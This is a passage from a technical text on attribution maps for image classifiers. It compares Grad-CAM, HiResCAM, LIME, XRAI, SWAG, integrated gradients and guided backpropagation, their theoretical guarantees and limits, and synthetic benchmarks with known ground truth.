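The weight of feature map k is the class score the network gives the photograph when only the areas that activate that map are visible. RISE is similar but uses random masks instead of the network's own feature maps. A layer with 512 feature maps requires 512 extra forward passes. A feature map that responds everywhere leaves nearly the whole photograph visible, so it gets a high weight even if it has little to do with the class.

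Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, drop the averaging step and multiply each value by its own slope:

HiResCAM(i,j) = Σ_k ∂F/∂A_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j)

HiResCAM is input times gradient, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If a single fully connected layer follows, the cells add up to the class score minus the bias. Grad-CAM does not guarantee this, because it averages the gradients and can therefore highlight cells that the network did not use. On networks with global average pooling, the gradients are equal in all cells, so the two methods agree. Despite its name, HiResCAM has no more cells than Grad-CAM.

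### What a 7 by 7 grid can show

A 7 by 7 map has only 49 values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, so each value covers a cell 32 pixels wide. A highlight made of whole cells must be at least 32 pixels wide to contain an upright bird's leg 15 pixels wide, so its IoU with the leg is at most 15/32, or 0.47. In 14 of the 32 possible horizontal positions, the leg straddles two columns of cells. A highlight that contains all of it must then be at least 64 pixels wide, which lowers the maximum IoU to 0.23.

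Bilinear enlargement hides the blocks without adding detail. It puts each cell's value at the centre of its block and computes every other pixel as a weighted average of the values at the nearest centres, without using the photograph. Between a cell with a value of 1 and a neighbour with a value of 0, the map falls linearly over 32 pixels. A threshold of 0.5 puts the edge of the highlight on the border between the two blocks, while 0.2 moves it 9.6 pixels outwards and 0.8 moves it 9.6 pixels inwards.

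If one column of cells has the value 1 and its neighbours 0, the highlight is 32 pixels wide at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of about 0.77 would make the highlight as narrow as the leg, but it would still run straight down the middle of the column wherever the leg was. Interpolation can place the border of a large object more precisely than the grid lines do if the cell values are proportional to how much of the object each block contains, but training a classifier doesn't ensure that they are.

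The blocks sometimes remain visible after enlargement. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found the same square patterns in the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of three transformer networks that end in 7 by 7 grids.

A finer grid helps locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, so that its final grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. They counted an error if none of the network's five most probable classes had both the right label and an accurate enough box. The error rate fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, although the modified network was slightly worse at classification. It also had an extra convolutional layer and more training, so the grid may not account for the whole improvement.

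### Why a cell depends on more than its block

The area of the image that can influence a cell is its receptive field. A 3 by 3 filter on the image depends on an area 3 pixels wide, and a second 3 by 3 filter on top of it depends on 5. Pooling layers speed up this growth, because neighbouring positions in the layers above them lie further apart in the image. Each layer widens the receptive field from r to

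r + (k − 1) × j

where k is the width of the filter and j is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, has thirteen 3 by 3 convolutional layers with four pooling layers in between. Working through them gives a receptive field of 196 pixels for each cell of its final 14 by 14 grid. The cell's own block is only 16 pixels wide.

A bright cell marks where the network detected a pattern, but some of the pixels that produced the response may lie many cells away. Draelos and Carin consider enlarging the map acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships. This supports trusting a highlight's approximate position, but not its border.

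### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers. Its attention layers update each token using information from the others. ViT-B/16, a standard model, divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens and computes its prediction from the class token.

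To apply Grad-CAM, a program drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 by 14 grid. The k-th numbers of these tokens form feature map k, and the formulas stay the same. After the last block of ViT-B/16, only the class token affects the prediction, so all slopes for the patch tokens are zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* therefore used the values at the input of the last block, after normalisation. Other transformers, such as Swin-B, end in a 7 by 7 grid that Grad-CAM can use directly.

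A token is less closely tied to its patch than a cell is to its block, because attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image. In the benchmark, Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, whose linear attention gives every position access to the whole image. Grad-CAM's mass fraction was 0.27 on the larger of two EfficientViT versions, compared with 0.58 on ResNet-50 and 0.18 for an evenly spread map. EfficientViT's final features were also much more uniform across the image than Swin-B's.

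Grad-CAM++ maps are also unstable on transformers with global attention, where every token can draw on every other. The benchmark measured how much maps change when the image changes slightly, with 0 meaning no change. On ViT-B/16, which uses global attention, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.2 and Grad-CAM scored 1.9. On Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows, both scored about 0.2.

The cause is the division in the formula for a_k(i,j). In a convolutional network, the feature maps usually come out of a ReLU, so they contain no negative values. Since only positive slopes count, the denominator 2 + g × Σ A_k can't fall below 2. A transformer's token values can be negative, so the denominator can come close to zero, and a tiny change in the image can then produce a very large weight. The simplified formula isn't exact for transformers, because attention contains a softmax, but the full formula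 has the same weakness.

Negative values can't fully explain the difference, since Swin-B has them too. *Does Explainability Transfer?* attributes it to global attention, which couples all positions and makes the terms of the denominator more likely to cancel. Grad-CAM averages gradients without dividing by such a sum.

A second run on 100 images showed that a few extreme cases dominated the average. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ had a median score of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a worst value of 523. On MaxViT-S, another transformer with global attention, it produced no usable map for 78 images. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on ViT-B/16 in this run instead of 1.9 because the software and the choice of layer were different. The exact figures therefore matter less than the ranking.

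### LIME

Superpixel maps have much sharper borders than class activation maps. In most superpixel methods, a segmentation algorithm divides the photograph by colour and position without using the classifier. The classifier affects which segments are highlighted, but the segment borders would be the same for an untrained network.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For images, LIME greys out random sets of superpixels, runs the classifier on each altered image and fits a linear model to the class scores. If z_n(s) is 1 when superpixel s is visible in altered image n and 0 when it is grey, LIME chooses the constant b and the superpixel scores c_s that minimise

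Σ_n π_n × (F(x_n) − b − Σ_s c_s × z_n(s))²

The weight π_n is larger for images closer to the original. Implementations usually also penalize large scores. Every pixel in superpixel s then gets the score c_s. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, out of 2⁵⁰ possible combinations.

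The scores from the fit depend on how the images are weighted, which the map doesn't show. In the earlier example, either the bird's head or its wing pattern is enough for the label, so the class score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 if both are grey. With equal weights for all four combinations, each part gets a score of 0.5, as with integrated gradients. As the weights concentrate on images closer to the original, both scores fall towards 0, because hiding only one part doesn't change the class score.

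The segmentation limits what LIME can find. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the regression uses the on-off values of the superpixels rather than the image itself. If the bird's head and body share a superpixel, LIME gives them the same score even when the classifier uses only the head. A superpixel may also include both the bird and its background, for example when a white bird stands on snow.

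LIME segments images with Quick-Shift by default. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes the segmentation as crucial to the explanation. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports poor segmentation when objects are partly covered or the image is noisy, and lets users draw the superpixels by hand. Drawing them by hand can improve the outlines, but it also builds the user's idea of which parts are relevant into the map before the classifier has run.

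### XRAI

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) combines superpixels with integrated gradients. It computes integrated gradients twice, once with a black baseline and once with a white one. A single black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, so it misses most of a black beetle. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a pixel's distances to black and white always add up to 1, which gives dark and bright pixels the same chance of a high score.

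XRAI then segments the photograph six times, from fine to coarse, so that the result depends less on any one segmentation. It widens every segment by 5 pixels, because the scores on the two sides of a thin edge often belong together. Starting with an empty mask M, it repeatedly adds the segment s with the highest average score among its new pixels:

gain(s) = (1 / |s \ M|) × Σ IG_i, for all pixels i in s but not in M

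Here s \ M means the part of s outside the mask. The order in which segments join the mask is their ranking.

Summing over a segment lets positive and negative pixel scores cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" probability from 0 to 1, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. The dog's pixel scores then sum to −0.4, even if many of them are high and positive.

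If a segment matches an object exactly, XRAI's widening extends it 5 pixels beyond the object on every side. For the 100-pixel square in the earlier example, that alone would reduce the IoU to 0.83.

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested XRAI on ImageNet with two convolutional networks. They blurred each photograph, restored the highest-ranked areas first, and tracked either the classifier's accuracy or its softmax probability for the class. They also compared the maps with object masks. The table gives areas under the resulting curves, so higher values are better.

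| Method | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, accuracy | Inception, softmax | Inception, accuracy | Object masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.710 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 | not given |

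XRAI matched the object masks far better than Grad-CAM did, but the two were almost level on the tests based on the classifier's output, where Grad-CAM was ahead on one of the four curves. The segments thus improved how well the maps outlined objects much more than how well they selected the evidence the classifier used.

The large gap between XRAI and plain integrated gradients is partly due to the test, which plots the curves against the compressed file size of the restored image instead of the number of restored pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because counting pixels would penalise connected regions, but scattered pixels compress poorly, so the choice favours region-based methods. An edge detector that ignores the classifier also beat integrated gradients with a black baseline on the ResNet-50 accuracy curve.

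### SWAG

SWAG, short for superpixels weighted by average gradients, needs only one forward and one backward pass. Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *SWAG*, divide the image into about 300 superpixels and give each the average of a per-pixel map M over its pixels R_s:

SWAG_s = (1 / |R_s|) × Σ M_i, for all pixels i in R_s

The per-pixel map comes from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU.

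Averaging scores within superpixels can change how regions rank. Suppose a bird's head has a total score of 1 but shares a 2,000-pixel superpixel with the bird's plain body, while a twig has a total score of 0.2 in a 200-pixel superpixel. The bird's superpixel averages 0.0005 and the twig's averages 0.001, so the twig ranks higher even though its total score is a fifth of the head's.

Hartley and colleagues also tried superpixels that depend on the classifier. Their segmentation algorithm, SLIC, assigns pixels to clusters by a distance D that combines differences in colour (d_c) and position (d_s), to which they added the difference in gradient score (d_g):

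D = √((d_c/w_c)² + (d_s/w_s)² + (d_g/w_g)²)

The constants w_c, w_s and w_g set the influence of each term. Another version leaves out colour. The table gives each version's time per image and its results on the ImageNet deletion test. Lower results are better on this test because the class score should fall quickly.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Time, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.105 | 0.142 | 0.03 s |
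| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 | 4.76 s |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.124 | 17.5 s |
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 30.6 s |
| SWAG, colour superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.18 s |
| SWAG, colour and gradient | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.18 s |
| SWAG, gradient only | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.10 s |
| Guided backpropagation, no superpixels | 0.051 | 0.074 | not given |

The scores improved as the superpixels relied less on colour, and they were best with no superpixels. LIME's score on ResNet-50 also improved, from 0.126 to 0.099, when Hartley and colleagues replaced its colour superpixels with gradient ones. Both results suggest that borders drawn from colour don't match the areas that influence the network's output.

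A retraining test gave a different ranking. This test removes the highlighted pixels from the images and retrains the network on what remains. A larger drop in accuracy means that the highlighted pixels held more of the useful information. On photographs of birds, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.17 to 0.18 for the three versions of SWAG, 0.22 for Grad-CAM and 0.23 for guided backpropagation alone. Per-pixel scores may highlight the pixels that most affect a trained network but leave enough of the surrounding object for a new network to learn from.

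Draelos and Carin point out that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, so the gradient-based borders may come partly from edges in the photograph. When Hartley and colleagues used the plain gradient to score colour superpixels on ResNet-50, the deletion result was 0.190. Using an edge detector instead of the gradient gave 0.188.

### Hierarchical segmentation

A fixed number of superpixels suits some objects better than others. *Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) introduces xAiTrees, which instead builds a tree of segments by merging small regions step by step into larger ones. The merging order depends on either edges in the photograph or a per-pixel attribution map. xAiTrees hides each sufficiently large region in turn and measures the effect on the classifier. It then finds the regions whose effect stands out from that of their neighbours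 in the tree. Finally, it adds the importance of each region to that of the larger regions that contain it, so a dog's eye gains importance from the dog's face.

On photographs of cats and dogs, hiding the regions that LIME selected changed the predicted class in 7% of cases. Hiding the regions selected by the best version of xAiTrees, which used a tree based on guided backpropagation, changed it in 63% for VGG-16 and 55% for ResNet-18. With a comparable tree based on image edges, the figures were 51% and 41%, respectively.

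These percentages don't account for how much of the image each method hides. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also measured the effect per hidden pixel. On VGG-16, the edge-based tree had only about a fifth of Grad-CAM's effect per pixel, so much of its advantage came from hiding larger areas. The tree based on guided backpropagation came close to LIME but was below Grad-CAM. On ResNet-18, that tree had a much larger effect per pixel than either LIME or Grad-CAM.

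They also tested whether people could recognise a classifier's bias from the maps. They trained three networks on biased collections, such as one in which every cat sat on a cushion, and showed 34 volunteers five maps per method. With Grad-CAM, no volunteer named the cushion and 97% thought the network was focusing on the animal. An edge-based version of xAiTrees did better, but only 19% of volunteers named the cushion. This version scored regions by how far hiding them moved an image in a ranking of its class. For dogs photographed behind bars, 47% of volunteers identified the bias with xAiTrees and none did with Grad-CAM. For cats photographed with people, 36% did with xAiTrees and 12% with Grad-CAM.

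## What the formulas guarantee and what they cannot show

Some properties of attribution maps follow from their formulas alone, so they can be proved without object masks and hold for every photograph as long as the proof's assumptions are met. The best-known of these properties, completeness, constrains the sum of the scores but not where they fall in the image.

### Completeness

Completeness means that the scores of integrated gradients add up to F(x) − F(x′). The proof is short. As α moves the image from the baseline to the photograph, the chain rule divides the change in the class score among the inputs:

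dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total rise, and integrating each term on the right gives IG_i.

This argument does not require a straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues note that other paths from the baseline to the photograph also satisfy completeness but give different scores. One example is F = min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight path, x1 is always the smaller value, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. If x1 rises first and x2 second, F stays at 0 until x2 starts to rise, so x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. Averaging the scores from both orders gives each variable 0.5. All three pairs of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the first to the third is "somewhat subjective".

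*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows that bending the path while keeping its two ends can only move credit from some pixels to others. If a classifier were a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, every path would give the same map. The path matters only because pixels interact throughout an image classifier. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a path that adds coarse structure before detail. The paper notes that the usual axioms do not determine the path, and that neither its path nor the straight one is guaranteed to be faithful.

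Integrated gradients offers one guarantee about position. If the class score does not depend on a pixel, that pixel scores zero, because its slope is zero everywhere on the path. But a pixel the classifier relies on can also score zero.

### What a score implies about small changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients, we cannot safely conclude from a positive score that increasing the input would raise the class score, or from a zero that the input makes no difference. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score that the method would give it for its own function alone.

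Completeness can give an input the same score in two models that respond oppositely to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model is f(x) = x. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. However, a small increase from x = 1 raises the first output and lowers the second.

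The general theorem states that for any behaviour near the photograph and any score, there is a piecewise linear model that has both. A user who sees only the score therefore cannot reliably tell a rising model from a falling one. In the worst case, the user's rates of correct answers for rising models and for falling models add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of small changes considered and that the family of models is rich enough to contain the counterexamples. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

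Trained networks may behave better than the worst case over all possible networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and tested how well attribution methods predicted the output's response when one input changed by up to 10% of its range. On images, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. Single pixels rarely affect a prediction, so this test is hard for any method and provides little evidence about whether a map finds the right region. For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and running the model again.

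### Black objects and black baselines

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. Kavak and Wachinger call this baseline blindness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates it with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark in the map when the baseline is black. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* rejects a black baseline for skin cancer images because melanomas are often dark and would therefore score almost zero.

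Nearly black pixels also lose most of their score against a black baseline. If two pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9 and the same average slope of 2, they score 0.2 and 1.8. Against a white baseline, with the same slopes, they score −1.8 and −0.2, so the darker pixel now has the larger absolute score. Sarpong and Commey object that such scores mix importance to the model with distance from zero.

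An attribution map can satisfy completeness and still assign nothing to the object. Suppose a classifier gives a pure black bird on a white background a score of 0.90 and an all-black image a score of 0.01. The bird's pixels match the all-black image, so they all score zero, the background receives the entire 0.89 difference, and the mass fraction on the bird is 0. This is defensible as a comparison with an all-black image, since only the white background was added, but it is useless for showing where the classifier detected the bird.

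The proposed remedies replace the baseline, the path or both. The maximum distance baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* sets every value to the end of the range furthest from the original value. Every pixel then differs from the baseline by at least half the range, but the baseline is a crude negative of the photograph and still contains much of the information it should remove. A blurred copy contains less of that information. However, blurring hardly changes flat areas, so the interior of a large black object can still score close to zero while edges and texture stand out.

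*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) removes the need to choose a baseline by following a path from a blurred image to the sharp one. For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends a counterfactual baseline, a plausible scan that closely resembles the original but no longer contains evidence for the class. On a straight path between the two scans, tissue that is identical in both scores zero, as intended. The map then depends on the quality of the counterfactual scan.

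Random noise is a simpler baseline, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. Averaging over many baselines makes these matches harmless. Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), uses training images as baselines, so no single colour is bound to score zero. It needs more samples than integrated gradients before its scores add up accurately.

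Kavak and Wachinger instead draw each value from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey and clip it to the valid range, which extends one standard deviation to either side. About 16% of the values in a draw are therefore exactly black. A black pixel value scores zero if the value drawn for it is also black, but the chance of this happening in all of 16 draws is negligible. On three datasets and two classifiers, the average over 16 draws ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures and second on the other two.

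Some competing methods used a generative model to produce a curved path. Such a path can give credit to a pixel that has the same value at both ends, because the value may change along the way and then return. When Kavak and Wachinger straightened the paths but kept their endpoints, the results were as good or better, so the benefit had come from replacing the black baseline rather than from the curves.

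Averaging over baselines can move the blind spot without removing it. For a purely linear classifier with weights w_i, the average score is w_i times the difference between x_i and the mean baseline value. If the baselines are noise centred on mid-grey, a mid-grey pixel therefore scores zero on average. Real networks can avoid this because their slopes vary from one baseline to the next.

### Why guided backpropagation draws sharp edges

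Guided backpropagation and deconvolution produce much cleaner maps than the plain gradient. All three work backwards from the class score and differ only in what they do at each ReLU. The plain gradient passes a value down only if the ReLU's input was positive when the network processed the photograph. Deconvolution passes down only positive values, whatever the ReLU's input was. Guided backpropagation passes a value down only if both the value and the ReLU's input were positive.

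Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a small untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with many random filters, a ReLU and one fully connected layer. For an image patch y, only filters w with a positive response, w·y > 0, pass anything back. Random filters point in all directions, but those with a positive response all point partly towards y. Their other components cancel on average, which leaves the patch itself:

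E[w × 1(w·y > 0)] = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the filter weights, and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The plain gradient multiplies each of these filters by a weight from the last layer. Half of those weights are negative, so the copies of the patch cancel and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the copies add up. Another class has different positive weights, but their average is the same, so the map shows the same image for every class.

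Small filters make the reconstruction easy. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A network without local filters gave a less recognisable picture with 70,000 hidden neurons than the convolutional network did with 64 filters. Deconvolution produces only noise in the basic network but recovers the image once the network includes max pooling, which keeps the largest response in each small window. The largest responses are mostly positive, so pooling has roughly the same effect as the ReLU condition that deconvolution omits. The match is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

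The theorem does not cover trained networks, whose filters are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that training makes the reconstruction partial because early filters respond to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and what remains looks like a clean drawing of the object. They also found that two neurons in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-16 had very similar weight distributions, and concluded that the choice of class should hardly affect the map.

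Two tests on that network are consistent with them. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two random classes changed the plain gradient map far more than the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps. Nie and colleagues then altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

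A guided backpropagation map can therefore trace an object's border without explaining why the classifier chose the class. This makes the method's good deletion results in the tests of Hartley and colleagues harder to interpret, because removing a photograph's strongest edges may lower the score of almost any class.

### What Grad-CAM loses by averaging

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. Suppose a network has one feature map of four cells, and its class score is a weighted sum of those cells. The weights, which are also the gradients, are 4, 0, 0 and 0.

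| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 4/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 1 and makes the two upper cells equally bright. But the top right cell has a gradient of zero, so changing it would not affect the class score. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and highlights only the top left cell.

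Averaging can also hide evidence. If the top right gradient were −4 instead of 0, the average would be 0 and the Grad-CAM map would be blank, even though the top left cell would add 4 to the class score and the top right cell would subtract 4. More generally, as Draelos and Carin describe, a feature map's contribution to a Grad-CAM map has the same pattern as the feature map, or that pattern with all signs reversed, whatever the individual gradients are.

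### A theorem about parts the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prove that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight areas that have no influence on the output. Their network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the class score, apart from a narrow strip where filters overlap the border. The remaining weights and the filters are random, with mean zero and standard deviation τ, as in a network before training. If V is greater than 20, the average Grad-CAM score of every cell satisfies

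E[Grad-CAM(i,j)] ≥ ((V − 20) / √V) × √(h′w′ / (16π)) × (τ² / (hw)) × ‖m‖

The feature maps have h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values in the image patch under the cell. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black. It does not depend on whether the patch can influence the output, so it is the same for a hidden patch as for a visible one with the same ‖m‖.

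Grad-CAM can highlight hidden cells in the lower half because it uses a single weight for each feature map. The upper half alone determines that weight, but Grad-CAM applies it to the lower half as well. In a random network, the weighted sum for a hidden cell is as likely to be negative as positive. The final ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore describes an average over many random networks, and a particular hidden cell may stay dark in any one of them.

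Training could change this, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found scores in the hidden area of a trained network. They justify using a single linear layer on the grounds that this has been the usual design since ResNet. But a standard ResNet applies global average pooling before that layer, which gives every cell of a feature map the same weight. Such a network cannot give zero weight to only half of a feature map, so the situation in the theorem does not arise.

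### HiResCAM's guarantee

For networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly how much each cell contributes. The class score is

F(x) = b + Σ_ij Σ_k w_k(i,j) × A_k(i,j)

where b is the bias. The gradient of F with respect to A_k(i,j) is w_k(i,j), so HiResCAM's score for a cell is the very term that the network adds for that cell. A cell whose weights are all zero must score zero.

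The proof covers networks with global average pooling before the final layer, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, where CAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. It does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, or maps from earlier layers. The formula still produces a map in those cases, but the gradient is only a local slope and the products need not add up to the class score. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every convolutional architecture. For sensitive uses, they recommend choosing a network that the proof covers.

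They also measured how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact contributions, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without global average pooling. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the exact ones in all 20 object categories. HiResCAM's error was zero, which the proof already guarantees.

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to cells, not to the pixels beneath them. In a network trained by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM left 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% could have no effect on the output. Pixels in the rest of the blank area can influence cells higher up because the receptive fields overlap. A blank area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the pixels there.

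### Averaging as a projection

In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues gave a general account of what averaging removes. They arrange the gradients in a matrix G with one row for each of the N cells and one column for each feature map. Grad-CAM replaces every value in a column with the column's average:

W = (1/N) × 1 1ᵀ G

Here 1 is a column of N ones. Geometrically, this projects each column onto the uniform direction, in which all cells have equal weight, and discards any spatial variation in the gradients.

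The loss matters when the activations change by a small amount ΔA. The true gradients predict a change in the class score of ⟨G, ΔA⟩, the sum of all gradients times the corresponding changes. Grad-CAM's weights predict ⟨W, ΔA⟩, and the difference between the two is at most

‖G − W‖ × ‖ΔA‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the four-cell example, G is (4, 0, 0, 0) and W is (1, 1, 1, 1). The difference is (3, −1, −1, −1), with a sum of squares of 12, compared with 16 for G itself. Raising the top left activation by 0.1 would increase the class score by 0.4, but Grad-CAM's weights predict 0.1. They predict the same increase for the top right cell, where the true change is zero.

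Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's error, ‖G − W‖, is at least as large as that of the best rank-one approximation of G. A rank-one approximation also uses one spatial pattern for all feature maps, but that pattern can be fitted to the gradients, whereas Grad-CAM's is always uniform. The two errors are equal only if no other pattern fits better than the uniform one.

This happens when the layer feeds directly into global average pooling, as in the last block of a ResNet, where Grad-CAM matches HiResCAM. If all four gradients in the example were 1, both methods would give (1, 1, 0, 0). The accuracy of a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 is therefore limited by the coarse grid and the large receptive fields, not by averaging the gradients.

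HiResCAM keeps all of G, so its error by this measure is zero. But a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better match with the object. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, locates objects better with only part of G.

### How large a target has to be

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also derive a rule for when the last layer's grid is too coarse. A target that covers a share ρ of the image occupies about

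n = ρ × H × W

cells of an H by W grid. After bilinear enlargement, the highest point of the map lies at the centre of a cell. The map can therefore pass the pointing game only if the target contains the centre of the brightest cell.

A target less than one cell wide can fit between two neighbouring centres. If it is half a cell wide and half a cell high and is placed at random, it contains a centre in only a quarter of cases. Otherwise, no choice of weights can put the highest point on the target. A span of one full cell in each direction is enough to include a centre. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ask for two cells, partly because each cell of the deepest layer combines a 2 by 2 block of the layer before it. Two is a cautious choice, but it ensures that the target always contains at least one whole cell.

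A block of two by two cells covers 4/49 of a 7 by 7 grid, or about 8% of the image. In a 224-pixel image, that is a square of 64 by 64 pixels. On a 14 by 14 grid, a block of two by two cells covers 4/196 of the image, or about 2%.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues call this a geometric argument rather than a theorem, because real targets are not rectangles aligned with the grid. They tested the rule on photographs and brain scans. The rule can fail when a target is narrow. A vertical strip 20 pixels wide that runs the full height of a 224-pixel image covers 8.9% of the image, or 4.4 cells, so it meets the rule's size requirement. However, the strip is only 0.6 cells wide and contains no cell centre in more than a third of its possible positions. The rule also applies only to the highest point of the map. A four-cell target is large enough for the peak to land on it, but far too small for a 7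 by 7 map to trace its outline.

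## Synthetic images in which the evidence is known

Researchers who construct both the images and the task can decide which pixels determine the correct answer and mark them in a mask. The mask can then serve as a reference for judging whether an attribution map is faithful, which an outline drawn on a photograph cannot.

Most of these benchmarks show shapes on a background that is the same for every class, with labels that depend only on the shapes. The mask is a valid ground truth only if the background doesn't help predict the label. The network must also be accurate, because a network that performs at chance could be responding to anything in the image. It must also use all of the marked pixels, not just some of them that are enough to predict the label.

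High accuracy does not guarantee this last condition. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge. The other had a round shape in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the full images and on versions showing only the shapes near the edges, but did no better than chance when it saw only the central shapes. Scoring a map against a mask of both shapes would therefore penalise it for correctly leaving the central one blank. Training on two images is extreme, but larger training sets can also contain more evidence than a network needs.

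### Questions about rendered objects

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from 10,000 computer-rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what a small blue ball is made of, and outputs one of 28 answers. The question determines which object matters, so one scene can have several masks. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about a single target object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several objects.

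The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues used only correct answers for the comparison. The table gives average results for three masks: the target object, targets larger than 1,000 pixels, and all objects in the scene. Rank accuracy, unlike the mass fraction, depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

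| Method | Mass fraction, target | Mass fraction, large target | Mass fraction, all objects | Rank accuracy, target | Rank accuracy, large target | Rank accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
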